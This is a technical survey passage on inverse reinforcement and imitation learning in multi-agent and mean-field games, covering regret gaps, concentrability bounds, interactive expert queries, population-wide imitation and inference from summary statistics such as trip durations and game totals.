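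Anahtarci and colleagues extended the theory to games with a fixed end and a changing mean field, such as a single rush hour. Here the learner has to match the expert's averages at every step, because a population could match the totals over the whole period and still make its motorway trips at the wrong times. They prove that, for this version, the distance from the best value of the objective shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of updates.

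In these games that go on forever, a discount factor makes the mathematics easier, but it also gives this month's traffic more weight than next year's. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) drops the discount factor and has agents maximise their long-run average reward. The standard convergence proofs depend on discounting to make errors about the distant future fade. The paper instead uses a part of the transition probabilities that is common to all states and actions. For example, if every move had at least a 10% chance of following the same fixed distribution, subtracting that part would leave probabilities that add up to 0.9, which would play the same role in the proof as a discount factor of 0.9.

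They prove that their gradient methods converge, both for rewards that are linear in known features and for kernel rewards. The proof requires that the effect of the population's starting state eventually disappears under every possible policy and mean field. This would exclude a malware model in which some computers, once infected, can never recover. The recovered policies closely matched the experts' in a model of consumer choice and in a malware game where the assumption holds.

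Both of these methods are for self-interested agents. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (Cao, Li and Wang, 2026) returns to the cooperative case, where the learner should look for a single objective for the whole population. Each agent has one cost for deviating from a target that depends on the group's average state, and another for its effort. The population minimises the sum of everyone's costs, and the learner has to find the weights on the different parts of that sum. Random disturbances can grow with an agent's state and effort, and some weights can be negative, which earlier methods didn't allow.

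In this model, an agent's best action is a fixed linear response to its own state plus another to the group's average. The algorithm first finds weights that explain the response to the agent's own state, then weights that explain the response to the average. Cao and colleagues prove that it converges to weights that reproduce the expert's behaviour, and that the system remains stable throughout. The weights aren't unique (doubling them all leaves the behaviour unchanged, for instance), but the theory describes every set that works. A second version doesn't require a model of how the agents' states evolve, provided the recorded trajectories are varied enough. Simulations supported both versions.

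### What the typical agent hides

Although these methods describe a population by its distribution, most still get it by following individuals. MFIRL and MF-AIRL count states in individual trajectories. Yang and colleagues needed to know how many users moved between each pair of topics, which can't be worked out from the number of users on each topic. The kernel and average-reward methods assume the mean field and the feature expectations are known exactly, but in practice would estimate them from trajectories too. How much error this estimation causes with limited data is still an open question for the kernel method.

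In principle, someone could supply those two averages without any trajectories. But in the route-choice test, the kernel had a reference point for every combination of congestion level and route, so the expert's policy can be worked out from its averages, just as it can from a full table of state and action frequencies.

All the mean-field methods here also assume that the agents are alike. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent's state can include its type, which helps if the learner can observe the type. Otherwise the typical agent may be misleading. Suppose that half the commuters would accept an extra 10 minutes to use the river road, and the other half would accept an extra 10 minutes to use the motorway. Half the commuters take each road and both roads take 20 minutes, just as if everybody cared only about time. If roadworks then add 5 minutes to the river road, nobody switches,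 but a learner that assumes identical commuters predicts that the motorway's share will rise to 75%. The learner could detect the two groups from records of the same people over several mornings, because commuters with these preferences keep to one road, but not from a daily count of the cars on each road.

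## Is it enough to copy what a group of experts did?

Rewards are so hard to recover in a game that it is tempting not to try. If a group already behaves well, a learner could copy what its members do and ignore why they do it. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning turns the frequencies in the records into a policy for each agent:

π(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s),

where N(s) is the number of times state s appears in the records and N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a there. If s never appears, this is 0/0, and the programmer has to pick something, such as making every action equally likely. A lone agent that copies well seldom ends up in such a state. In a group, another agent may lead it there on purpose.

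### Drivers who obey and drivers who don't

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends a route to each driver. The app's makers want to train a new version on records of an old one that worked well.

If every driver obeys the app, the new version only has to leave each of them as well off as before. The *value gap* is the largest shortfall among the drivers,

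max over i of [Jᵢ(old) − Jᵢ(new)],

where Jᵢ is driver i's expected total reward. But drivers can ignore the app. The *regret* of a version is the most that any one driver could gain by disobeying while the others obey, and the *regret gap* is the new version's regret minus the old version's.

When agents choose independently, with no app to coordinate them, the corresponding measure is exploitability, which is zero exactly when they are in a Nash equilibrium. Researchers also call it the Nash gap. For two-player zero-sum games, some researchers add both players' possible gains instead of taking the larger one.

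With one agent, the value gap and the regret gap are always equal. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy's value, which cancels when the expert's regret is subtracted from the copy's. With several agents, the two gaps can differ. Suppose the experts at the one-lane bridge obey a traffic light and average 2 each, while the copy makes A wait and B cross every morning. Nobody gains by deviating from either arrangement, so the regret gap is zero, but A averages 1 under the copy instead of 2. Tang and colleagues prove that if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward function and every possible deviation, the value gap must be zero too. The opposite failure, a large regret gap with no value gap, is harder to rule out.

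### The junction nobody visited

The *occupancy measure* of a joint policy is a table of how the group divides its time between states and joint actions. For runs of H steps,

ρ(s, a) = (1/H) × Σ P(the group is in state s and takes joint action a at step h),

where the sum runs over the steps. Matching this table amounts to Abbeel and Ng's method with a separate feature for each state and joint action, so it closes the value gap whatever the rewards are.

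It still isn't enough. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the copy's occupancy measure matches the expert's exactly, but the regret gap grows in proportion to H. Two agents share the same reward, and a mediator (the app) recommends an action to each:

1. At the start, the expert mediator recommends action 1 to both agents. This takes them onto a road that pays nothing for the rest of the run.
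2. If agent 1 takes action 2 instead, they come to a junction.
3. At the junction, the expert would recommend action 3 to both. That leads back to the road that pays nothing, and agent 1 can't prevent it alone.
4. The copy recommends action 1 to both at the junction. If agent 1 takes action 2 again while agent 2 obeys, they reach a road that pays 1 at every remaining step.

Agents that obey never reach the junction, so the two tables agree. But in a run of H steps, agent 1 can gain H − 2 by disobeying the copy (8 when H = 10), while no agent gains by disobeying the expert.

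The gain from disobeying the copy is the sum of three parts:

- how much better the deviator does under the copy than under the expert, making the same deviation;
- what the deviator would gain by disobeying the expert;
- what the agent loses by obeying the copy instead of the expert.

In the example, the three values are 8, 0 and 0. The 8 depends on what the expert would have told agent 2 after agent 1 had left the route. Records of obedient agents never include this, so more records wouldn't help.

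Oddly, agent 1's disobedience in this example makes agent 2 better off too. The example proves that the copy isn't an equilibrium, but the disobedience is hardly exploitation, since it hurts nobody.

Exact matching works if the experts visit every state, because the table then determines what they do in each one. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove this and show that the table must include actions as well as states. In their three-state game, the experts average a reward of 2/3 per step, while a copy that spends exactly the same time in each state gets a reward of −1 at every step, because its agents use different actions to move between states.

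Suppose that one wrong step can do at most some amount u of harm, and that the experts spend at least a fraction β of their time in every state. Plain cloning then has a regret gap of at most order εuH/β, where ε is its average error in the states the experts visit. This guarantee is weak because β can shrink exponentially as runs get longer. Letting the learner practise in the environment improves the guarantee on the value gap, but not this one. Tang and colleagues propose two methods. Both also assume that a wrong step does at most u of harm. The first, MALICE, removes the 1/β by reweighting the errors. If some deviation would make a junction 50 times as common as it is in the records, an error there counts 50 times as much. The second, BLADES, doesn't require the experts to visit every state, but it needs an expert who can answer questions. It simulates each deviation and asks what the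 expert would recommend in the states that result.

Both methods go through every possible deviation one by one. An agent with two actions and ten states faces 20 combinations of state and recommendation and can respond to each in two ways, so it has 2²⁰ ways to behave, or more than a million. Tang and colleagues left practical versions to future work.

### How far can an opponent steer play?

Real experts visit some states often, some rarely and some never. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, worked out how much data cloning needs as a result. They consider two players in a zero-sum game whose experts, μ_E and ν_E, are in equilibrium. Let d(s; μ, ν) be the discounted share of time that play spends in state s under policies μ and ν. The *concentrability coefficient* is

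C = max over s of d(s; μ*, ν_E) / d(s; μ_E, ν_E),

where μ* is a best response to the learner's copy of ν_E. (The full definition considers every best response, and adds the same ratio with the players' roles swapped.) Put in words, C measures how much more common a state could become if one player set out to take advantage of the copy. If a state takes up 1% of the experts' time but a best response would bring play there half the time, the ratio is 50.

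With N recorded runs, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the exploitability of the cloned policies is at most

C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(|S| |A| log²(2|S|/δ) / N),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the larger player's number of actions. If C is ten times as large, the learner needs a hundred times as many runs for the same guarantee. If a best response leads somewhere the experts never go, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

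For any method that learns from fixed records, there is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain really is the other's loss, with infinite C in which the learner's exploitability averages at least 1/(1 − γ), however many runs it sees. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help. In Tang and colleagues' game, a learner that knew them could steer from the junction back to roads it had seen, but in this one each combination of actions at the critical state leads somewhere different.

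Freihaut and colleagues also suggested that, with unlimited data, C would settle at its value for the experts' own policies. Only opponents who respond sensibly to the experts would then matter. This was too hopeful, as Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, showed using a game with only three states. Agent 1 wants a high payoff and agent 2 wants a low one. In the first state only agent 2's action counts. It leads either to a quiet room, where the payoff is always 0, or to a room where the two play a small game at every step. Suppose the payoffs to agent 1 in that room are:

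| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays up | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays down | −3 | 5 |

In the game room, an expert in agent 1's position plays "up" 80% of the time and averages 1 point per step whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 therefore always chooses the quiet room, so the records contain no examples of play in the game room. A clone trained on these records has no data for that room and plays "up" and "down" equally often there. If agent 2 now enters the game room and plays "left", the clone averages −0.5 points per step and agent 2 gains half a point per step, whereas it would have lost a point per step against the expert.

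The number of runs needed therefore depends on C_max, the largest value C could take for any policies the learner might end up with. Any method that learns from fixed records needs at least order C_max/ε² runs to get exploitability down to ε, and cloning needs at most order C_max²/ε². So no method that uses the same records can improve on cloning's dependence on ε. Cloning can still need many runs, however. If one recorded run in 1,000 reaches the game room, and it takes 64 visits to estimate agent 1's mix at a given step to within about 5 percentage points, the learner needs about 64,000 runs.

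C_max is hard to calculate even for small games. Bergerault and colleagues show that finding the lowest exploitability compatible with a given matching error is also hard, even for somebody who knows the whole game. The problem is *PPAD-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

They do identify games in which cloning is safe, where each expert's policy is a best response to anything the others might do. One copy's mistakes then give no other agent a new reason to change its policy, and exploitability is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)² for n agents with cloning error ε and discount factor γ. With two agents, a discount factor of 0.9 and one wrong action in 1,000 (an ε of 0.002), this limit is 0.8, compared with a maximum possible exploitability of 20 if rewards lie between −1 and 1. The drivers at the bridge have no such policy, because each should cross only if the other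 waits.

### Asking the experts new questions

Recorded runs show what experts do in the states they chose to visit. If the experts will answer questions, the learner can go to the state an opponent would take it to and ask the experts what they would do there. In the three-state game, 64 answers from the game room would replace the 64,000 runs.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* offers two methods that work this way. One of them, MAIL-BRO, assumes an oracle that computes a best response to the learner's current policy. In each round it plays that best response against the current policy, picks one of the states reached, asks the expert for an action there and shifts the policy towards the answer. The oracle is a strong assumption, because computing a best response normally requires the reward function, which the learner doesn't have.

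MURMAIL does not need the oracle. It trains the opponent to seek states where the learner's policy differs most from the expert's, measured by the sum of the squared differences in their action probabilities. The learner can estimate this sum by sampling the expert's action twice in the same state, because the chance that the two actions match shows how predictable the expert is.

A later, faster method, MAIL-WARM, explores before it imitates. It keeps one player on the expert's policy and, for each state and step, trains the other player to reach that state at that step. It then lets these trained explorers play against the expert, records the expert's actions and clones them, before swapping the players' roles and repeating. Any state that an opponent has a reasonable chance of reaching will appear in these records often enough. This doesn't contradict the result about fixed records, because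 the learner now chooses which records to collect.

| Method | What it needs | Expert data for exploitability ε | If ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Records of every state an opponent might steer to | C_max²/ε² | 4 times the data |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert answers and a best-response oracle | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Expert answers | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Expert answers | 1/ε² | 4 times |

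Freihaut and colleagues prove that no method can improve on 1/ε², even if it can ask the experts questions. These rates leave out factors that depend on the size of the game. For MAIL-WARM, the factor is H⁷|S|³|A|³, or about 240 trillion for a game with ten steps, 72 states and four actions.

The experiments needed far less data than that. Two agents raced to a corner of a three-by-three grid, a game with 72 states because the agents can't share a square. More data did not make the cloned policies less exploitable, but the policies from MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM became less exploitable with more queries to the experts, and MAIL-WARM needed significantly fewer queries. In the earlier experiments, though, cloning could beat MURMAIL when the recorded data covered the important states well.

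All of these methods treat each state as unrelated to the others, so they can't handle a game with billions of positions. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each state and action by a list of known features. The learner can then apply what it knows about familiar positions to similar unseen ones, so the coefficient for features can be far smaller than C_max. The features mustn't be too crude, though. If every state had the same features, the records would cover them perfectly, but the learner couldn't tell the states apart. The number of questions the paper's interactive method needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. A version with neural networks clearly beat cloning at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

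### When everybody imitates

In a very large population, no single opponent can steer play, but the imitators' own mistakes can. *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, Kolev and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the whole population adopts a cloned policy. It defines the *Nash imitation gap* as the exploitability of that policy.

The answer depends on what the crowd affects. Suppose it affects only the rewards, as when people dislike crowded beaches but can walk to any of them. With cloning error ε over H steps, the gap is at most

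H² (r_max + 2L_r) ε,

where r_max is the largest reward and L_r measures how sharply rewards react to changes in the mean field. The H² is the same as for a single agent, which can make a mistake at any step and pay for it at every later one.

If the crowd also affects the transition probabilities, the bound becomes

[H² r_max + 2(1 + L_P)^H (L_r + r_max) / L_P²] ε,

where L_P measures how sharply those probabilities react. This grows exponentially with H. A few wrong actions shift the population, the shift changes where everybody's actions lead, and that shifts the population further.

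Ramponi and colleagues illustrate this with an "attractor" game. Everyone starts in a good state, and there is a bad state that gives a reward of −1 per step and that nobody can leave. In the good state, the wrong action always leads to the bad state. The right action leads there with probability L times the share of the population already there, capped at 1. At the equilibrium, everyone takes the right action and the bad state stays empty.

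Suppose L is 1 and the copy takes the wrong action 1% of the time. If x is the share in the bad state, the share one step later is

x′ = x + (1 − x)(0.01 + 0.99x).

Starting from zero, the share in the bad state rises to 1.0%, 3.0%, 6.8%, 14.0% and 26.8% over the first five steps. Early losses roughly double because the share still in the good state is squared at each step and then multiplied by 0.99. A single imitator among experts is affected only by its own mistakes, so its chance of being in the bad state by step 5 is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

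| Step | One imitator among experts | Everyone imitates | One careful agent among imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 3% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 27% | 23% |
| 7 | 7% | 72% | 70% |
| 10 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column is a problem for how Ramponi and colleagues use the game. Their formula for the gap adds up the shares in the middle column, which gives 3.6 over ten steps. This assumes that an agent who always takes the right action would stay in the good state, but the crowd pulls careful agents out of it too. An agent actually gains only about 0.19 by being careful, however long the game lasts. So the game shows how badly a population of imitators can do, not how much one of them could gain by deviating. This is almost the reverse of the junction example, where the copy did as well as the expert but left a large incentive to deviate.

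Ramponi and colleagues prove no matching lower bounds, so their theorems alone don't establish that the gap can grow exponentially. No such lower bound seems to have been published since. But a small addition to the attractor game makes the gap grow exponentially. Everyone is offered free insurance that pays, at each step, the share of the population in the bad state. The insurance pays nothing at the experts' equilibrium, so they have no reason to take it, and a clone never takes it either. In a population of clones, anyone who takes it gains exactly the 3.6. For very small error rates, this gain roughly doubles with each extra step.

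Ramponi and colleagues' remedy is to change what the learner compares. MFIRL and MF-AIRL hold the mean field at its observed values, so they in effect look at one imitator among experts and see the 5%. The bound for that approach is exponential too. The learner should instead compare the experts' occupancy measure with that of a population in which everyone uses the learned policy, which reveals the 27%. If ε′ is the largest difference at any step, the gap is at most

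[(2L_r + r_max) H + 3L_P r_max H²] ε′.

With L_P and r_max equal to 1 and L_r equal to 0, the multiplier on ε′ is 310 for 10 steps and 1,220 for 20. For cloning, the multipliers on ε are 2,148 and about 2.1 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the remedy's advantage, because ε′ already includes the drift that ε leaves out. To make ε′ small, the learner must work out how the whole population would move under each policy it tries, which is the planner's problem rather than the individual's. Ramponi and colleagues left a practical algorithm for this to future work.

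These results assume that a given policy always produces the same sequence of mean fields. In *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) add shocks that hit everyone at once, such as a sudden change in the weather. Their bounds still grow exponentially with H for cloning and quadratically for matching the population's occupancy measure. They also prove that one imitator among experts loses at most order H²ε in reward compared with the experts, even if the crowd's effects are abrupt. These are all upper bounds, as in the earlier work.

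With such shocks, a good policy has to respond to where the crowd is. In one of the three simulated games, people on a beach with 20 positions want to be near a bar unless more than 10% of the population is there, and random events move everyone at a given spot. The experts adjust to the crowd, but a clone that sees only its own position learns their average response, which may suit neither a crowded bar nor an empty one. In all three games, a clone that could also see the population's distribution came closer to equilibrium. Its advantage in matching the experts' rewards was smaller in the game where people want to gather at nightclubs.

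## What can be inferred from a summary of each run?

Even the simplest cloning method needs a record of what the experts did in each state. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski asked what a learner can infer from much less, using an example with only one agent. Alice can travel to work by any reasonable route, and she cares about the scenery, which differs between routes. The question is whether an observer who knows only how long each trip took can infer anything about her taste in scenery.

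How much a trip's duration reveals about Alice's preferences depends on the map. If a forest route takes 30 minutes and the route through town takes 20, a 30-minute trip shows that Alice gave up 10 minutes to see the forest or to avoid the town. If both routes take 25 minutes, every trip lasts 25 minutes whatever she likes, so no number of recorded durations would reveal which route she prefers.

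The *summary function* is the rule that turns a full trajectory into the smaller record the learner sees. Alice's summary function keeps only the duration. The function can be random, for example if the clock is unreliable, so in general it gives P(y | ζ), the probability of record y given trajectory ζ. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski assume that the learner knows this function. A learner that doesn't know it could estimate it from a few runs for which it has both the summary and the full trajectory.

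Many datasets look like Alice's. Walls block cameras, and GPS receivers lose their signal. Mouse clicks are much easier to log than eye movements. Full records take up storage and bandwidth, so people often keep only the figures they expect to need. Poker players hide their cards on purpose, and data owners may release only summaries to protect people's privacy.

### Adding up the possibilities

Let θ stand for the unknown reward. The probability of one record is the total probability of all the trajectories that could have produced it, so the likelihood of θ given records y₁, …, y_N is

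L(θ) = Π Σ P(yᵢ | ζ) P(ζ | θ),

where the product runs over the records and the sum over all possible trajectories. P(ζ | θ) is the same step-by-step product as for a full record.

Suppose Alice also has a lakeside route that takes 30 minutes, and that three possible tastes would lead to these choices:

| Alice's taste | Forest (30 min) | Lake (30 min) | Town (20 min) | Chance of a 30-minute trip |
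|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves trees | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Loves water | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| In a hurry | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% |

Five 30-minute trips are about 1,800 times as likely if the traveller loves trees as if the traveller is in a hurry. But they are exactly as likely if the traveller loves water, so observing more trip times will never show which of the two the traveller loves.

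Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If two rewards produce the same data, anything computed from those data will also be the same for both. A summary therefore leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the full trajectories do, and usually more. In the commuter example, the extra ambiguity hardly matters for predicting trips on the same roads, but it would matter to someone planning to cut down the forest.

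Computing the sum takes the most work, as it did for gaps in a record. A walker who can go in four directions has nearly 17 million possible sequences of just 12 moves.

For some summaries, the learner doesn't need to list the trajectories. If the summary is a trip's duration, the learner can track the probability that Alice is at each place and hasn't yet arrived, updating these probabilities one step at a time. The probability that she arrives at step 12 is the probability of a 12-step trip. On a 13-by-13 grid, this takes fewer than a thousand multiplications per step. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's exact method lists the trajectories because they wanted it to work with any summary function.

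In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) found a similar shortcut for trajectories with gaps. Solving a set of linear equations gives the probability of getting from one end of a gap to the other by any path, and one set can cover many gaps. They tested this on 1,832 taxi routes by deleting a stretch from the middle of each. With less than 40% of the middle links missing on average, it hardly mattered how the learner treated the gaps. With 90% missing, the linear equations gave clearly better rewards than ignoring the gaps, while a method that summed over only the short paths across each gap did worse than ignoring the gaps.

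The summary can be a single snapshot. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer what a person wants from the state of a room after the person has acted in it. They sum over the possible pasts step by step, as in the shortcut for durations. If a vase stands intact in the middle of the room, where a careless person would probably have knocked it over, the learner infers that the person cares about vases. If the vase stands in a far corner that the person had no reason to visit, its survival is no evidence either way, so the learned reward gives it almost no weight, and a robot that has to pass through that corner breaks it. In another test, a toy train is running and one of two batteries is gone. The learner can't tell whether the person wants the train running or dislikes batteries, so it infers both.

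### Simulating instead of summing

When no shortcut exists, the learner can simulate. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's first approximation, a *Monte Carlo* estimate, tests a candidate reward in four steps:

1. Find the best policy for that reward.
2. Simulate many runs of the policy, for example 1,000.
3. For each real record y, average P(y | ζ) over the simulated runs.
4. Multiply these averages together.

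If 900 of the 1,000 simulated trips last 30 minutes, the estimated probability of a 30-minute trip is 90%. Likely trajectories turn up more often in the simulation, so the learner doesn't have to calculate each trajectory's probability. It doesn't need the transition probabilities either, as long as it has a simulator that follows them.

Rare records are a problem because a record with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 simulated runs, and a single estimate of zero makes the whole product zero. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski prevent this by adding a small constant to each estimate. This helps little when the records are times in milliseconds, because hardly any simulated time will match a real one exactly.

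Their second approximation, *approximate Bayesian computation*, only asks for simulated records that are close to the real ones. The learner summarises the simulated runs in the same way as the real runs, then measures the distance between the two sets of records, for example as the difference between their average durations. The approximate likelihood is the probability that this distance is no more than a chosen tolerance ε:

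L_ε(θ) = P(distance ≤ ε | θ).

If only identical sets have a distance of zero, then setting the tolerance ε to zero gives the exact likelihood, but the learner might never find a match. A larger tolerance produces more matches but also accepts more wrong rewards. Multiplying the approximate likelihood by prior beliefs about the reward gives a probability distribution over rewards, which shows how much uncertainty remains.

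Both approximations require solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. To limit the number of candidates, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fit a smooth surface through the results so far and use it to choose which reward to try next.

They tested the methods on walkers who start at the edge of a square grid and get a large reward for reaching the centre. Two or three kinds of terrain, such as swamp or forest, carry unknown penalties, and 5% of moves go astray. The learner is given only each walk's starting point and number of steps, which is Alice's problem with many possible homes.

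In a speed test with 200 walks and no terrain, the exact method slowed down steeply as the grid grew, while the two approximations slowed down much less. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski then compared accuracy on grids 9 and 11 cells wide, leaving out walks of more than 12 steps so that the exact method could finish. Over 30 repetitions, all three methods did better than random guessing, with no significant difference between them. The approximations also recovered the penalties reliably on larger grids. Different starting points probably helped, since each offers a different choice of detours. But some sets of walks were consistent with a wide range of penalties. In one example, the walks determined the ratio between two penalties but not their size.

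### Right times, wrong eye movements

The walkers followed the model that the learner assumed, but real people may not, as two studies of menu search showed. Both studies used data from an experiment in which 21 people looked for a given item in an eight-item drop-down menu. They modeled the searcher similarly, as a simulated agent that learns by reinforcement where to look next and loses reward for every millisecond it spends.

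The first study, *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016), began by fitting one parameter, how long the eye rests on each item, to the task times alone. The fitted model took 0.93 seconds on average, compared with 0.92 for people. When the parameter was instead set to a value from earlier literature, the model took 1.49 seconds.

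But the close fit was misleading, because the errors in trials where the item was in the menu and trials where it wasn't had cancelled out in the average. When the item was missing, the model took four to six times as long as the people did, and it looked at 6.0 items before giving up, compared with 1.9 for the people.

Kangasrääsiö and colleagues then compared the times separately for trials with and without the item. They also added a delay for clicking and a chance of remembering the whole menu after one look. With those changes, the model looked at 1.8 items when the item was missing. The new summary exposed the error, but the researchers had to think of the missing mechanisms themselves, with eye-tracking data to guide them.

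The later study, by Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, inferred a full probability distribution for three of the model's parameters. With the most probable values, the model's task time was 980 milliseconds when the item was present, compared with 970 for people, and 430 when it was absent, compared with 470. The number of eye movements matched less closely, at 3.1 for the model and 2.2 for people when the item was present, and 1.4 and 1.9 when it was absent.

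A comparison of the two studies shows how this can happen. These are the results for trials with the item present, using the version of the first model with both the clicking delay and the memory:

| | People | First study | Later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task time | 970 ms | 980 ms | 980 ms |
| Eye movements | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Inferred time per look | – | 290 ms | 260 ms |
| Inferred delay for clicking | – | 300 ms | 50 ms |

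One simulated searcher looks twice and then clicks slowly, while the other looks three times and clicks almost at once. Both take equally long, so total time alone can't distinguish them. A model can therefore match a summary closely without reproducing the behaviour behind it. The later study's distribution did show that the clicking delay was still uncertain, which a single best estimate would have hidden.

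Summaries also make the learner depend more on its model of behaviour. A full record lets the learner check the model against each recorded action, but with a summary it uses the model to fill in everything it can't see. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely right. They work out exactly how far an observed policy can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong, but they assume that the learner knows the policy, which a set of task times doesn't provide.

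Someone who can still choose what to record can make inference more accurate by choosing a suitable summary. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (2026) finds that, for inferring how an environment works, summaries of observed outcomes give more accurate results than summaries of utility. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) trains a network to find a short summary that leads to nearly the same conclusions as the full data. This reduces the computation needed for inference when the full data are available or can be simulated, but it can't recover information that someone else's summary left out.

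Newer methods of this kind also use neural networks in place of a hand-picked distance. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes approximate Bayesian computation as the classic example of inference from simulators, and networks that learn probabilities from simulated data as the more recent approach. Researchers have been slower to study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, whose input Rawat and Rust still defined in 2026 as recorded trajectories or the expert's policy.

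### Learning from 25 players' scores

Solving a new reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward soon becomes impractical. The later menu study tried 1,000 candidate rewards and, for each one, trained an agent on 5 million simulated menu searches. *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2023) presents AILAD, a method that trains one agent and adjusts the reward during training. The aim was to imitate people playing a strategy game with up to 1,258 actions at each step.

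AILAD resembles MA-GAIL in using a classifier, or *discriminator*, that tries to tell the agent from the experts. But this discriminator never sees an action. It sees only a list of totals at the end of each level, such as the number of shots fired, and estimates the probability D that the list came from a human player:

D = p / (p + q).

Here q measures how often the agent itself has been producing such totals, which the program estimates from the agent's recent runs. The discriminator learns p, and with perfect training p would be how often the players produce them. At the end of the level the agent gets the reward

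log D − log(1 − D) = log(p / q).

Suppose that exactly two shots appear in 20% of players' records but only 5% of the agent's. The agent's reward for two shots is then log 4, or about 1.4. If the agent starts firing two shots in 40% of levels, that reward drops to log ½, or about −0.7. The reward is zero for every total when the agent's totals have the same distribution as the players'.

To match that distribution, the agent has to vary its play as much as 25 different people do. Before each level, the program draws a list of random numbers, z, and gives it to the agent as an extra input. The numbers have no set meaning, so the agent can learn to play aggressively for some values and cautiously for others, whereas a single policy would tend towards an average style that none of the people use.

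The 25 people each played ten levels. The first level was a tutorial and the last served as a test, so the other eight gave 200 records for training. Each record had seven totals: shots and stabs by the player's team, shots and stabs against it, and uses of each of three special abilities.

Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues compared AILAD with an earlier method, CARMI, which also needs only totals. CARMI gives the agent a target list of totals and penalises it by its distance from the target. The formula for the distance never changes and gives every total the same weight, so it ignores relationships between them, such as whether people who shoot a lot tend to stab less. They trained both methods on the same data for the same length of time. They also trained versions of AILAD with parts removed or changed. This table gives the overall difference between the distributions of the agent's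 and the players' totals (lower is better):

| Method | Training levels | New level |
|---|---|---|
| AILAD | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AILAD without the random input | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| AILAD without pre-training the discriminator | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| AILAD, discriminator updated as often as the agent | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| AILAD, discriminator fixed after pre-training | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| CARMI | 0.33 | 0.59 |

AILAD beat CARMI on every total except stabs on the training levels, where they tied. A fixed discriminator did worse than CARMI, and one that changed too often gave the agent a moving target. The random input made a smaller difference than the discriminator, and without figures for how much results vary between training runs, it's hard to know how reliable that difference is.

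The totals in the discriminator's list were only part of the story. These are averages on the new level, and the last three rows are measurements that neither method used in training:

| | Players | AILAD | CARMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Stabs | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Distance between team members | 5.0 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Health lost by the team | 39% | 70% | 73% |
| Levels won | 91% | 56% | 7% |

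CARMI fired about 70% as many shots as the players and won less than a tenth as often. AILAD was much closer, but it lost 9% of the time on a level that no player lost. As with the menus, similar totals can come from different play. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues accept that they can offer few guarantees about behaviour. They want to tell game designers what totals to expect on a new level, and for that purpose the totals may matter more than how the agent reached them.

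AILAD also does not recover what the players want. With perfect training, p measures how common a set of totals is, which depends partly on how many ways players can reach it. If players press buttons at random, most will end up with middling totals because more button sequences lead to them. p will then be highest for those totals, even though the players have no goal.

### Information the experts had and the learner doesn't

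A record of every step can also leave out something the expert saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, an ordinary method makes it appear that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time.

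Benac and colleagues assume the opposite, that the doctors are nearly always right, and ask how much information the record would need to have lost for that to be true. They first fit one reward function to all the runs, as usual, and hold it fixed. They then let the reward vary for each run, but only near certain recorded states, and look for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal. The average size of these adjustments measures the missing information.

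In simulated navigation tasks, where the true answer was known, the measure rose with the number of hidden facts behind the expert's choices, as it should. It was 1.2 when one hidden fact decided whether the expert turned left or right, 1.1 when one hidden fact decided two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts decided the two turns. In a cancer-treatment simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

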